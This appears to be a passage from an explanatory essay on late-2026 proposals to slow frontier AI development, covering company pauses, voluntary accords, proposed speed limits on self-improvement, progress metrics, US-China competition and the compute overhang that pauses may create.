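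On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. He proposed independent evaluators inside companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which it could do alone. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, and Elon Musk endorsed the proposal. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, as ETV Bharat reported.

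The competitors agreed most readily on measures that barely slowed them down. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reports that the three companies had already been working together on safety for several weeks. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, the White House Accord that six companies signed at the end of September was voluntary. Gan points out that the accord requires safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

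Some companies did slow down on their own. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its strongest models in September and later said that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work but continued smaller-scale research.

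At 15 points a year on the Epoch index, six weeks of progress is less than two points, and continuing research should recover part of that. The delay is still evidence against the simplest version of the race model, because Anthropic had no large lead in public scores. But the delay is much too short to show that a company would accept falling far behind.

Amodei also called for legislation, since voluntary measures wouldn't bind every company. His principles include a speed limit on self-improvement, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. OpenAI replied within hours, proposing to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence and to raise that limit as safety methods improve. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes OpenAI's leaders suggesting something similar years earlier, an agreement to limit the frontier's growth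 to a certain rate each year.

Such an agreement needs a measure of progress that competitors trust. According to *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested using the perplexity of its base models, which measures how badly a model predicts text. But a company could improve its AI's research skills in later training without changing the base model's perplexity, so a limit based on this measure alone could miss the progress that matters most for self-improvement.

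A limit on all companies would keep the gap between them roughly constant, while a pause by one company lets others catch up or overtake it. In Gan's model, when one company adopts the coordinated pace alone, its rivals slow down only partway to that pace. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports critics' concern that a common slowdown would strengthen the leading companies just as others are trying to catch up.

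ChinaTalk argues that a slowdown in the United States would shrink its lead over China less than many people expect, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. If American companies delayed each model's release by another six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from. American companies could still make progress internally during that delay. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the lead more, though ChinaTalk thinks they probably wouldn't eliminate it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project propose slowing both countries. In their *AI 2040* plan, which he discussed with Lawfare, the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to each other so that neither feels forced to race.

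A pause can also make the next step larger. If a company's available computing power keeps growing four- to sixfold a year, a training run that starts six weeks late can use about 20% more of it. After a two-year ban on large runs, the first new run could use 16 to 36 times as much, and the resulting model might be far better than the last one. A limit on the yearly rate of progress would reduce this danger if it still applied when companies resumed training.
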